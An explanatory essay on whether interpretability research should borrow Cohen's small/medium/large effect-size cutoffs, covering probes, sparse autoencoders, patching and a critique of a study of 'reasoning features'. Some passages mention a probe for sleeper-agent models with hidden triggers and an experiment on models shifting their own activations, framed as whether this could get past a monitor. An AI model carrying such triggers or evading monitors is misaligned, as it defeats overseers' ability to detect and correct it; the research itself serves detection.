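# Should interpretability research use fixed effect-size cutoffs from behavioral science?

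## How claims about a network's mechanisms are tested and measured

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behavior by the computations inside it. A large language model, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, learns these computations in training, and its developers do not design them. Researchers therefore make claims about them, such as that one part of the network detects French, another copies names, and a third makes the model refuse requests. They test these claims with numerical measurements, and someone has to decide how large a result must be to support a claim.

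Some interpretability papers judge effect sizes by cutoffs from psychology. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed calling a difference between two groups small at d = 0.2, medium at 0.5 and large at 0.8, where d is the difference in standard deviations. Suppose a researcher finds a unit inside a model that is more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text, with d = 0.8. Cohen's labels would make this a large effect, but it isn't enough to establish what the unit does. A larger d would not help much, because the researcher has only compared the unit's activity on two kinds of text.

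### Reading a network and changing it

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One version of Meta's Llama, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, which its layers revise one after another. The list at a given layer and token is called an *activation*. After the last layer, the model converts the activation into a score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely it is to be the next token. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a browser tool that lets non-experts run interpretability experiments, divides the methods into those that read an activation and those that change one and measure the effect on the output. Reading an activation shows what information is present, while changing it shows whether the model uses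 that information.

The basic object in reading a network's activations is the *feature*, a direction or unit that researchers claim represents something, such as the French language. Single neurons often make poor features because one neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network trained to rewrite each activation as a few active features out of many. Given a sentence about the Colosseum, it might activate a feature for Rome, one for buildings and a few dozen others, and leave thousands at zero. A *probe* is a small classifier trained on labeled examples to predict one property from the activations, such as whether a statement is true.

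*Ablation* is the least selective way to change a network. The researcher removes a component's contribution, by setting it to zero or to its average, and checks what the model then gets wrong. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out that an ablation may disturb the handling of any information in the prompt. "The Colosseum is in", for example, conveys that the text is English, that it concerns a location and that the landmark is the Colosseum. *Activation patching* is more selective. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves the activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while replacing one activation with its saved counterpart. If the answer moves from Rome toward Paris, that activation carried information about the landmark. *Steering* adds a direction to the activations at a chosen strength, and with the right direction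 a model will refuse a harmless request.

A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components that researchers claim carries out a particular task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for one in GPT-2 Small, a small, early language model. The model's task was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They attributed most of the model's performance on this task to 26 of its 144 attention heads, which are components that move information between tokens.

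### Four claims, from weak to strong

With these tools a researcher can support quite different statements about the same component. Take refusal as the behavior:

1. The feature differs between texts. It is more active, on average, on requests that the model refuses than on requests that it answers.
2. A probe can read the property out. Given the activations for a single new request, it predicts whether the model will refuse.
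3. Changing the component changes behavior. When researchers overwrite the activation, the refusal rate moves.
4. The component carries out a named computation. It detects harmful content, for example, and passes the result to the layers that produce the refusal.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, analyze the same behavior, refusal, using computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions. Its rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual, and evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on the next. A difference in the activation between texts is an association, and so is a successful readout from it. Both could also occur if some other concept in an earlier layer caused both the activation and the refusal. Overwriting the activation is an intervention that can test whether the activation itself affects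 refusal, but only for the prompts tested. It does not show that the activation is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the edit would work against new jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model past its safeguards). A counterfactual concerns a single case, such as what change to the activation would have made the model refuse a prompt it complied with. A claim that the network runs a particular algorithm implies many such counterfactuals, because an algorithm determines what would follow from each change to its steps.

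That is demanding, but it also makes the claim testable in ways that weaker claims are not. Wang and colleagues proposed that GPT-2 Small finds all the names in the sentence, discards any name that occurs twice, and outputs the remaining name. If so, repeating both names should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model favored the wrong name 23 percent of the time, against 0.7 percent on ordinary sentences. When the inserted sentence repeated John instead, the rate was 0.4 percent. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit. Still, the proposed algorithm predicted which repetition would cause errors, which an average difference in activity could not have done.

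Papers do not always distinguish the levels. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, examined ten interpretability papers and found none with a section on the assumptions its causal claims needed. For patching, these include that the chosen components cover every causal pathway and that the patch does not activate a dormant parallel circuit. Five papers offered a validation score as causal support without distinguishing the two. A single coder graded the small, hand-picked sample, so the results show that these problems occur in well-known work but give little evidence of how common they are.

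Definitions can blur the levels too. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use "feature" only for structures that both predict a concept and causally affect it. Anyone who calls a unit a reasoning feature in this sense is already asserting the result of an intervention. The looser usage, in which a feature is anything someone says represents something, assumes less.

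The weaker claims can still be useful. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the reverse engineering of a network into three steps: breaking it into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the description. A feature with d = 0.8 is a decent lead for the second step. Sometimes a readout is enough. Barez and colleagues describe a probe that Monte MacDiarmid and co-workers built for a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally until a trigger, such as a particular year, appears in its input. The probe separated triggered from ordinary behavior almost perfectly. It only had to raise an alarm, so its builders did not need to know how the model computed anything.

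### The measures

*Cohen's d* is the difference between two group means divided by their pooled standard deviation:

d = (M₁ − M₂) / s, where s = √{[(n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²] / (n₁ + n₂ − 2)}

Subscripted M, n and s are each group's mean, size and standard deviation. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses this form to rank SAE features, taking each feature's highest activation in a passage as that passage's value. In an invented example, a feature peaks at 3, 4, 6, 8 and 9 on five passages of reasoning, and at 1, 2, 5, 5 and 7 on five other passages. The means are 6 and 4. The variances are 6.5 and 6, which pool to 6.25, so s = 2.5 and d = 2 / 2.5 = 0.8.

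The groups overlap a good deal. The *area under the ROC curve* (AUC) measures this as the probability that a random member of one group scores above a random member of the other, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation. Of the 25 pairs of one reasoning passage and one other passage here, the reasoning passage scores higher in 18, which gives an AUC of 0.72. For two bell curves of equal width, d = 0.8 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.71, so a feature with a "large" difference can still rank more than a quarter of pairs in the wrong order. The sleeper-agent probe had an AUC above 0.99, which corresponds to a d of about 3.3 or more under the same bell-curve assumption.

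The *correlation* r applies when both quantities vary by degrees. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. Its formula divides the covariance of the two quantities by the product of their standard deviations:

r = cov(x, y) / (sₓ s_y)

Wang and colleagues used correlation to test their claim that certain attention heads copy the missing name to the output. The more strongly such a head attended to a name, the more it raised that name's logit, with r above 0.81 over 500 examples.

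All three measures have lost their original units, but the *logit difference* keeps them. It is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one, here Mary's minus John's. GPT-2 Small's logit difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences. In a sentence with exactly that difference, the model gives "Mary" about 35 times the probability of "John", because the ratio of the two probabilities is e raised to the logit difference.

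A *recovery fraction* compares a circuit with the whole model. Wang and colleagues replaced everything outside their circuit with average activations and found that the logit difference fell by 0.46, to 3.10. Dividing by 3.56 gives 87 percent. Patching studies often use a more general form:

recovery = (patched score − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score)

The clean score comes from the normal prompt and the corrupted score from the altered one. If these are 3 and −1, and patching raises the corrupted run's score to 2, recovery is 3/4, because patching closes 3 of the 4 points between them. Barez and colleagues note that this fraction can exceed 1 or drop below 0, and that it becomes erratic when the clean and corrupted scores are close.

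Choosing circuits by recovery alone can also favor the worse explanation. Wang and colleagues built a cruder circuit that left out several kinds of head, and its average came within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the circuit they defended. It was still the worse explanation, because the full model kept working much better than the cruder circuit when they knocked out further heads, at random or by type.

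### Size and certainty

An effect size measures how large a difference or relation is. Researchers use two other quantities to judge how sure they can be that it exists. A *p-value* is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference. A *95 percent confidence interval* is a range built by a procedure that captures the true value in 95 percent of repeated samples.

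The ten invented passages show that a large effect size need not be statistically significant. Their d is 0.8, but p is about 0.24, and the interval for d runs from roughly −0.5 to 2.1, so the data are compatible with both no effect and a very large one. With 500 passages in each group and the same d, the interval narrows to about 0.67 to 0.93. With 5,000 passages per group, even a d of 0.05 gives p near 0.01. Interpretability researchers can often make a trivial difference statistically significant just by collecting more text, because text is easy to obtain and models run fast.

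In *In-Context Neurofeedback*, Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) asked models to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns, showed them a score after each turn that a probe had computed from their activations, and told them to raise the score. Of 120 statistical tests, 45 were significant in the predicted direction, but every standardized effect was below 0.5, and the researchers judged the models' control over their own activations to be small. They were right to report both significance and effect sizes. Neither the p-values nor the label "small" establishes whether a shift of just under half a standard deviation could get a model past a real monitor.

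Confidence intervals usually cover only the uncertainty that comes from having sampled some texts and not others, so they leave out the possibility that a different circuit would explain the same results equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends that researchers also report uncertainty over explanations, and that they report the whole class of circuits when the evidence fits more than one.

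### What "fixed cutoffs from behavioral science" combines

The proposal to grade interpretability results by Cohen's labels bundles three choices, and a researcher could accept one and reject the others.

A fixed cutoff is the same for every model, task and use. In ACDC, a search algorithm that Barez and colleagues describe, the researcher sets the cutoff instead. The algorithm finds circuits by patching connections one at a time and deleting those that change the task score by less than the cutoff.

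Cutoffs also differ in whether they are *standardized*, meaning expressed in standard deviations. A rule that an ablation must lower the logit difference by at least 1 would be fixed but not standardized, because it is stated in logits.

Interpretability researchers have proposed fixed cutoffs of their own, as well as borrowing them from other fields. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) suggests calling a circuit stable if repeated searches, on at least 100 random redraws of the data, yield circuits with an average overlap above 0.8. The overlap is the number of parts two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The paper calls the cutoff tentative. Its match with Cohen's 0.8 is a coincidence, since Cohen's figure applies to a standardized difference, not an overlap.

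Objections to Cohen's labels usually apply to only one of these choices. If a feature's standard deviation depends on which texts the researcher happened to collect, that is a reason not to standardize, but researchers could still use a fixed cutoff in logits. If 0.8 reflects the kinds of differences psychologists study, that is a reason not to borrow the cutoff, but interpretability researchers could still choose their own fixed value of d. If a missed deception does far more harm than a false alarm in one setting and far less in another, that is a reason not to fix any cutoff, whatever its source or units.

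## What Cohen meant by small, medium and large

Cohen introduced his labels to help psychologists decide how many people to study. Other researchers then used them to grade finished results, and interpretability researchers have adopted them for the same purpose.

### A guess for planning a study

Cohen wanted to solve the problem of low *statistical power*. Power is the probability that a study will produce a statistically significant result if the effect it looks for is real. In *A Power Primer*, Cohen (1992) recalls reviewing the 1960 volume of a psychology journal and finding an average power of 0.48 for medium effects. Two other psychologists reviewed a 1984 volume and found no real improvement.

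Power depends on the sample size, the significance criterion and the true effect size. Anyone who fixes three of these four quantities can calculate the fourth. To compare two groups with 80 percent power at the usual 5 percent criterion, a researcher needs roughly this many cases in each group:

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the chosen criterion and power. Detecting a d of 0.2 requires about 392 cases per group, a d of 0.5 about 63, and a d of 0.8 about 25. Researchers can take the criterion and power from convention, but they have to specify d themselves before collecting any data.

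Researchers can often specify an effect size without labels. In his handbook on power analysis (second edition, 1988), Cohen describes a psychologist testing a treatment for an inherited disorder that impairs intelligence. If IQ among these patients has a standard deviation of 12.5, and the psychologist wants to detect a gain of 10 points, then d is 10 / 12.5 = 0.8. But if the psychologist measures learning with a new test, nobody knows the test's standard deviation or how many points the treatment might add. The psychologist may still expect the effect to be small or large, and the labels convert that expectation into a value of d. Cohen recommended them only when a researcher has no better basis for an estimate.

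Interpretability researchers seldom need to guess an effect size to decide how much text to collect. With 5,000 passages in each group, a study has 80 percent power to detect a d of about 0.056. Cohen's labels could still help researchers plan sample sizes when observations are hard to obtain, for example when each one requires training a separate model.

### Where the lines came from

Cohen wanted a medium effect to be one "visible to the naked eye of a careful observer", as he put it in the primer. He made a small effect noticeably smaller but not trivial, and put large as far above medium as small was below it. The handbook illustrates each level with familiar differences, including the heights of girls of different ages:

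| Label | d | Ages compared | Share of the younger girls who are shorter than the older girls' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.2 | 15 and 16 | 58% |
| Medium | 0.5 | 14 and 18 | 69% |
| Large | 0.8 | 13 and 18 | 79% |

The shares assume bell curves of equal width. Another of Cohen's examples of a large difference is the gap in average IQ between people with a Ph.D. and typical college freshmen.

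The values also reflect Cohen's impression of what behavioral scientists usually find. He admitted that his reading might have tilted this impression toward "soft" fields such as personality psychology, where measurements are noisy. In the handbook's example, two traits correlate at 0.25, and the test for each trait correlates at 0.63 with that trait. The test scores then correlate at only 0.25 × 0.63 × 0.63 = 0.10, Cohen's value for a small correlation. His value for "small" therefore partly reflects noise in psychologists' measurements. A researcher can record a network's activations exactly, so this reason to expect low values does not apply to interpretability research.

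Cohen thought "small", "medium" and "large" were relative to the subject and even to the method of a particular study, and he expected his values to fit some fields badly. He noted that physicists can often account for more than 99 percent of the variation in what they measure. He described the exercise of defining these terms as "fraught with many dangers", called his values arbitrary, and said they were based on nothing more reliable than his own intuition. He urged readers to set their own definitions wherever his seemed too high or too low for their field.

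The value of d depends on how a study is designed, as one of his examples shows. Men and women differ by 4 points on a test with a standard deviation of 16, so d is 0.25. If the researcher compares men with their own sisters, variation between families drops out, the effective standard deviation falls to about 12, and the same 4 points give a d of 0.33. Interpretability researchers make a similar choice when they compare matched prompts that differ in one word instead of unrelated collections of text.

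### One difference, several labels

Cohen set separate values for each common statistic. For a correlation, small is 0.1, medium 0.3 and large 0.5. A comparison of two groups is also a correlation, between group membership (coded 0 or 1) and the score, and for groups of equal size the conversion is

r = d / √(d² + 4)

A d of 0.8 converts to an r of 0.8 / √4.64 = 0.37. So a researcher can call a feature's difference large when reporting d, but must call it medium when reporting r for the same data. For regression, Cohen uses f², the share of variance explained divided by the share left unexplained. The same difference has an f² of 0.16, just above his cutoff of 0.15 for medium and well below his cutoff of 0.35 for large.

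The mismatch affects the sample sizes that the labels were meant to help researchers choose. In the primer's table, detecting a large effect takes 52 cases in total for a comparison of two means, but 28 for a test of a correlation. A researcher who planned for 28 cases when the true d was 0.8 would get a significant result only about half the time. For medium effects the two figures are 128 and 85, and a regression with one predictor needs only about 55. Only the small values agree closely, at 786 and 783. For medium and large effects, a researcher can thus roughly halve the required sample by picking a different statistic for the same comparison.

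Cohen knew about the gap and had an answer for cases where the two groups come from splitting a continuous quantity in half, as when a researcher sorts men into tall and short. The relevant figure is then the correlation with height itself, which is about 1.25 times the correlation with the tall/short grouping. On that scale, the cutoffs for d become 0.13, 0.30 and 0.47, close to the cutoffs for r. This answer works for texts split at the median of a toxicity score, but not for French and English texts, because no continuous scale underlies those two groups. Cohen also conceded that he would not call a correlation of 0.37 large, and said he was describing the separation between the means.

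### Aspirin and an entrance exam

The best-known case against the labels comes from medicine. In the 1980s, about 22,000 male American doctors took either aspirin or a placebo every other day. In the early results, there were 104 heart attacks among the men on aspirin and 189 among those on the placebo, with about 11,000 men in each group. The correlation between taking aspirin and avoiding a heart attack was about 0.034, a third of Cohen's value for a small effect, which means aspirin accounted for about 0.12 percent of the variance. Yet the men on aspirin had a little over half as many heart attacks, and the investigators ended this part of the trial early.

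Retellings often get the trial wrong. *Cohen’s Conventions for Small, Medium, and Large Effects*, a teaching handout from East Carolina University, wrongly says the men took a pill every day. Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, describe them as taking aspirin after a heart attack, but the trial excluded men who had already had one, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Physicians' Health Study (Aspirin component)* (2010). The trial was designed to test whether aspirin reduced deaths from cardiovascular disease, but the evidence on that was inconclusive. The full results did show about one fewer heart attack per year for every 540 men treated. Whether that benefit justifies the drug depends on its cost and side effects, which r does not measure.

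The correlation is so low mainly because heart attacks were rare. Primbs, Pennington and colleagues (2022), in *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?*, borrow a comparison from the psychologist Christopher Ferguson. A bulletproof vest has a large effect on survival among people who get shot, but a tiny one in a population that includes millions who never do. The same would happen with rare failures in a language model. Suppose an edit to the activations halves the rate of some failure. If the model used to fail on half its answers, r is about 0.26. If it used to fail on one answer in 10,000, r is about 0.003. In the second case, the edit could still be well worth making if the failure is dangerous, even though r is far below Cohen's cutoff for a small effect.

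Attempts to make r more vivid can exaggerate an effect. Psychologists Robert Rosenthal and Donald Rubin proposed showing a correlation as a pair of success rates centered on 50 percent. An r of 0.30 becomes 65 survivors out of 100 with treatment and 35 without, which looks far more impressive than "9 percent of the variance". Cohen praised the display in his handbook. For the aspirin trial, however, it would show a gap of 3.4 men per 100, when the real gap was about 0.8, because the display assumes that half of all the men have heart attacks.

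Large standardized effects can also be unimpressive. Cohen's example was an entrance exam that accounts for 20 percent of the variance in freshman grades. That is a correlation of 0.45, close to his cutoff for a large effect, but he thought it "no great shakes". Funder and Ozer imagine a population in which each extra year of education adds exactly one dollar to annual income. The correlation is nearly perfect even though the money is trivial, because r mixes how consistent an effect is with how big it is. Similarly, an edit that raised a token's logit by 0.01 on every prompt, with almost no variation, would have an enormous effect in standard deviations but change the token's odds by only 1 percent.

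### The dispute over small effects

Some psychologists concluded that the field had been too quick to dismiss small effects. Their favorite evidence is a calculation about baseball by Robert Abelson, which Cohen also discussed in 1988. Abelson asked how much of the variance in the outcome of a single at bat (hit or no hit) comes from differences in skill between major-league players. Colleagues and graduate students at Yale guessed 25 percent. The answer was about 0.3 percent, or r = 0.056. But the effect of skill adds up over the roughly 550 times a regular player bats in a season. A .300 hitter gets 165 hits and a .200 hitter gets 110, a difference large enough to decide who keeps a job.

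Funder and Ozer built a new scale partly on this argument. They call an r of 0.05 very small for explaining single events but potentially consequential in the fairly short run. An r of 0.10 is small, 0.20 medium and 0.30 large. They consider an r of 0.40 or more in psychology likely to be a gross overestimate that larger samples and replications will rarely confirm. They also report, citing Rosenthal, that Cohen told friends he regretted proposing his labels. Cohen doesn't mention any such regret in his primer, where he presents the labels again and notes that they have come into general use.

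Funder and Ozer offer their scale "somewhat tongue-in-cheek", since they argue in the same article that "small" and "large" mean nothing without a comparison or a purpose. Their scale is as tied to psychology as Cohen's, partly because they checked it against average published effects in that field. The sleeper-agent probe described earlier had an AUC above 0.99, which corresponds to an r of about 0.85 with equal groups. An r that high would be suspicious in a personality study, but it is quite believable for a probe that detects a state deliberately trained into the model.

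In 2022 Friedrich Götz, Samuel Gosling and Peter Rentfrow called small effects the indispensable foundation of a cumulative psychology. They argued that psychological phenomena, like genetic ones, have many causes, so each cause will have a small effect. They also argued that small effects can come to matter over time and across large populations, and that pressure to publish large effects encourages researchers to inflate their results.

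Primbs and colleagues reject the comparison with genetics because geneticists have a finite list of genes and can measure them accurately, while psychologists have no such list and use much coarser measures. In large datasets, nearly everything correlates with everything else, by as much as 0.10 in some areas according to one estimate, so a small correlation may not reflect any particular cause. They also think Götz and colleagues misdescribe the pressure on authors, since journals select for low p-values, not large effects.

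Neural networks are closer to the genome than to the mind in this respect, because a researcher can list every component and record its activity. This removes the problem of crude instruments, but the background correlations remain. A model has thousands of features, and with enough text a researcher will find many whose activity differs slightly between any two collections of text.

The most useful part of the exchange concerns the burden of proof. Primbs and colleagues say that anyone who claims a small effect will accumulate should provide evidence, or at least an argument that could be proved wrong. They point to a well-known test of unconscious bias, whose defenders appeal to accumulation but have neither demonstrated it nor specified how it would work. In *Not all effects are indispensable*, Anvari, Kievit and colleagues examined the 48 works that had cited the paper by Götz and colleagues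 by February 2022. Of these, 31 cited it to justify the importance of some effect, and none considered any argument against.

Anvari and colleagues distinguish the effect observed in a study from the effect the same thing would have where people want to use it. Repetition or a chain of consequences can make the second effect larger. In an experiment on 61 million Facebook users, messages about voting also influenced the users' close friends. The effect can also shrink as people get used to a stimulus, resist it or return to their usual state. When an American marriage counseling program based on research with middle-class couples moved to poorer populations, it had a positive effect at one site, no effect at six and a negative effect at one.

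Both kinds of process are plausible in a language model. Suppose steering makes each token of an answer slightly more likely to be deceptive. The shift might build up over a thousand tokens, because each token depends on the earlier ones. The model might instead correct an odd sentence after writing it. A researcher can find out by letting the model write complete answers and counting the deceptive ones, which is far easier than following people through years of daily life. Since this can be tested, an unsupported claim that a small per-token effect is harmless, or that it adds up, deserves little weight. Anvari and colleagues ask for reasons in both cases.

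### What can be said for the labels

Cohen accepted the risk of misuse because he thought a common frame of reference would do more good than harm. Psychologists of his time often reported p-values without any measure of effect size. The labels gave them a way to discuss size across scales that had no natural unit. If one attitude questionnaire runs from 0 to 40 and another from 0 to 1,000, an outsider learns little from "a difference of ten points" but more from "about half a standard deviation, a medium difference." SAE feature activations have the same problem, since nobody has an intuition for a difference of two units.

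Cohen's conventions are also defensible as a last resort. Effect Size FAQ's *Cohen's effect sizes* (2022) recommends using them only when a result can't be compared with a meaningful frame of reference. Even then, it says, they tell a researcher that an r of 0.25 counts as small, "and that's about it". In an early exploratory study, where nobody yet knows what the measure is good for, that label may be all a researcher can offer.

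The labels are perhaps most useful for keeping researchers from overrating their results. Cohen complained that researchers treat statistically significant effects as important without looking at their size. Interpretability researchers are especially likely to make this mistake because they can collect enough text to make even very small effects significant. Aoki and colleagues avoided it when they judged models' control over their own activations to be small despite many significant results. But a small r can still matter when the outcome is rare, as the aspirin trial shows, so a researcher should look at the raw counts before dismissing it.

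## Why a large difference does not establish a mechanism

Some researchers look for "reasoning features" by running a model on worked solutions and on ordinary text, then picking the SAE features whose activity differs most between the two. Ma and colleagues tested what features chosen this way respond to, using Cohen's d to pick the features and Cohen's labels to sort the results.

### Testing features that respond to reasoning text

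Ma and colleagues worked mainly with three open models, two from Google's Gemma 3 family and one from DeepSeek. They took reasoning text from two collections, one of solutions to hard mathematics problems and one of general questions answered with written-out reasoning, and ordinary text from the Pile, a large collection of web pages, books and other writing. For each configuration (a combination of model, layer and reasoning collection), they took 1,000 passages of each kind of text, cut them to 64 tokens, ranked the SAE's features by d and kept the top 100. The average d of these 100 features ranged from 0.675 to 1.043 across configurations, which is medium to large by Cohen's labels.

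A feature can get a large d without having much to do with reasoning. Written-out reasoning is full of phrases like "let me" and "wait", and a feature that responds to one of them will separate the two kinds of text. So the researchers found the tokens that activated each feature most strongly and inserted a few of them into ordinary passages. They tried eight ways of doing this, such as putting three tokens at the start or dropping a short phrase into the middle. For each method they computed a new d, between altered and unaltered ordinary passages, and they classified the feature by the highest of the eight:

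| d after insertion | p-value | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | below 0.01 | Token-driven |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | below 0.01 | Partially token-driven |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | below 0.05 | Weakly token-driven |
| Below 0.2 | or 0.05 and above, whatever the d | Context-dependent (effect "negligible") |

A second test covered 248 context-dependent features, up to 20 from each configuration. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, guessed what each feature detected and wrote counterexamples. Some were texts without reasoning, meant to push the feature above half of its maximum on reasoning passages. Others were paraphrases of reasoning passages, meant to bring it below 5 percent of that maximum. After up to ten rounds, Gemini judged each feature on all the evidence and classified none of the 248 as a reasoning feature. One feature responded to "First, I need to", and responded just as strongly when the sentence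 was about wiping a table. It did not activate when Gemini solved a word problem about marbles without using the phrase.

### Moving the cutoff

The paper's headline result is that between 45 and 90 percent of the selected features in a configuration are token-driven. That figure includes the weakly token-driven ones, so it depends on the cutoff of 0.2. The published counts for the 14 main configurations show what happens with a stricter one:

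| Lowest d that counts | Range across configurations | Share of all 1,400 selections | Configurations with a majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 45–90% | 74% | 13 of 14 |
| 0.5 | 29–75% | 56% | 10 of 14 |
| 0.8 | 23–66% | 44% | 4 of 14 |

Many of the selected features in these models respond to a handful of tokens at any of the three cutoffs, but whether *most* of them do depends on the cutoff. The result is weaker in older models. In two Gemma 2 models, only 1 to 8 percent of the features reach 0.8, and in two of the four configurations only 43 percent reach 0.2, slightly below the range in the abstract.

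All 248 features failed the second test, in which Gemini's counterexamples had to meet thresholds based on each feature's own maximum. Cohen's labels didn't set those thresholds, but they determined which features were eligible for the test. With the cutoff at 0.2, 364 features were eligible. A cutoff of 0.5 would have made 619 eligible, and 0.8 would have made 786 eligible. The 255 weakly token-driven features were never tested against counterexamples, although a feature that responds weakly to inserted tokens could also respond to something else. Most of them would probably have failed too, since all the tested features did.

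The 248 failures also raise doubts about the test. Ma and colleagues did not run it on any feature already known to track reasoning, so it is unclear whether such a feature would pass. Some of the counterexamples are debatable. Gemini offered one text as free of reasoning, but it describes a person working out which board goes at the bottom of a bookshelf by looking for the pre-drilled holes. The researchers limit their conclusion to single features, since a model could spread its reasoning over many.

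### Negligible effects and strongest effects

Under the sorting rule, an effect is negligible if d is below 0.2 or p is 0.05 or more. With 500 passages in each group, any d above about 0.12 gives a p-value below 0.05, so the p-value condition never changes the result. A d of 0.15 would be statistically significant, with p near 0.02, and still count as negligible. A feature measured at 0.19 would have a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.07 to 0.31, so its true effect could easily be large enough to count as small under the same rule.

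The second condition would cause serious errors in a smaller study. With 20 passages per group, a d of 0.6 gives a p of about 0.07, so a researcher following the rule would classify a medium effect as negligible only because they had collected too little text.

Taking the strongest of eight insertion methods does little to inflate the results by chance. If no method had any effect, the best of the eight would reach 0.2 for fewer than one feature in a hundred. One successful insertion is also enough to refute the claim that a feature ignores mere wording, so the choice makes sense for that purpose. It is less suitable for estimating how sensitive the feature usually is. In one configuration, putting the tokens at the start worked best for about 70 percent of the features. The researchers compared these passages with untouched text, not with passages that had random tokens at the start, so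 some of the increase may have come from disturbing the opening of the text.

### What ranking selects

Choosing the top 100 of 16,384 features (or 65,536 for the DeepSeek model) by d favors whatever best separates the two collections, and a common phrase can easily do that better than reasoning does. Cutting passages to 64 tokens probably made this worse, because people and models tend to announce their plans at the start of a solution. Sampling noise is again a minor issue. With 1,000 passages per group, the best of 16,384 features with no real difference would have a d of only about 0.18, so the selected features do separate the two collections.

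If d picked out features for reasoning in general, the two reasoning collections should have produced similar lists. In the Gemma 3 models, the two top-100 lists for the same layer shared only 11 to 32 features. Other measures of separation did not help either. When Ma and colleagues ranked one model's features by AUC, 95 of the top 100 were token-driven to some degree, as were 96 of the top 100 when ranked by how much more often they were active on reasoning text.

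Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, show that selecting features can make two groups look much more distinct. They trained an SAE on a model's activations for 1,000 solutions that had earned a high reward in training and 1,000 that had earned a low one. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which is near 0 when groups overlap and near 1 when they form tight, distinct clusters. The score was 0.005 with all 16,384 features. It rose to 0.79 when they kept only the features that individually separated the two groups and mapped those into a low-dimensional space, an increase they note comes from the selection.

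They also found a more mundane explanation for what the selected features had in common. A boxed final answer appeared in 99 percent of the high-reward solutions and 69 percent of the low-reward ones. A simple classifier given only the words, without the model's activations, separated the groups with an AUC of 0.75 on new examples. The study is small and reports single runs, but it shows that "good reasoning" features may mostly detect finished answers.

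### A large drop described as minimal

Ma and colleagues also steered one Gemma 3 model with each of its top three features, at twice the feature's highest activation on reasoning text. They tested it on competition mathematics and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. One feature cut GPQA accuracy from 37.9 percent to 13.6 percent, and the other two cut it to 20.2 percent and 33.3 percent. The researchers describe the results as "minimal changes or degradations", and in their abstract they mention only minimal changes.

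Cohen had a measure for comparing two proportions, called h, with the same cutoffs of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. For the largest drop it is

h = 2 arcsin √0.379 − 2 arcsin √0.136 ≈ 0.57

This is a medium effect by the convention the researchers used elsewhere in the paper. It is wrong to call it "minimal", because the model lost almost two-thirds of its correct answers.

Still, the drop does not show that the feature carries out reasoning. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would give about 25 percent. A model that scores 13.6 percent has probably stopped giving usable answers to many of them, as it might after any strong disturbance. The researchers did not steer with a random direction for comparison.

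Neuroscientists have run into the same problem. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing one brain region disrupted the birds' song, but birds with permanent damage to the region recovered. The disruption came partly from the shock to downstream circuits, so its size was a poor guide to what the region itself did.

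### The argument against any value of d

The general argument has four steps:

1. Cohen's d measures how well a feature's activity separates two groups of texts.
2. Many different properties of the texts can produce the same separation.
3. A claim about a mechanism says which property the feature responds to and what the model does with it, so it has to exclude the rival explanations.
4. Since the rivals can produce the same d, no value of d is enough to establish the claim.

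The magnitude of a measured difference is separate from its validity, which is whether the difference reflects what the researcher says it reflects. Suppose a feature has the value 1 whenever a passage contains "I need to" and 0 otherwise, and the phrase occurs in 40 percent of reasoning passages and 8 percent of ordinary ones. The means differ by 0.32 and the pooled standard deviation is about 0.40, so d is 0.81. The calculation is correct and the effect is large by Cohen's labels, but calling this a reasoning feature would be a mistake because it only detects a phrase.

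The fourth step needs a qualification, because a large d can rule out a particular rival explanation if the researcher has worked out the largest d that explanation could produce. In this example, a perfect detector of the phrase cannot get a d above 0.81, so a feature with a d of 2 must respond to something more. But this cutoff depends on the rival explanation and on the texts. If the phrase occurred in 60 percent of reasoning passages and 5 percent of ordinary ones, its detector would have a d of 1.45. A feature that responds to several such phrases could score higher.

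Ma and colleagues offer a reason to expect SAE features to pick up phrases. In their simplified model, an activation during reasoning is

h = a·v₁ + b·g

Here h is the activation, v₁ is the direction of a recurring cue such as the word "wait", and a is the cue's strength. The term b·g is everything that varies between pieces of reasoning, spread at random over many other directions. An SAE's training loss includes a penalty of λ per unit of activity. In the idealized case, this penalty shrinks the value along each direction by λ/2 and sets it to zero if it was smaller than λ/2.

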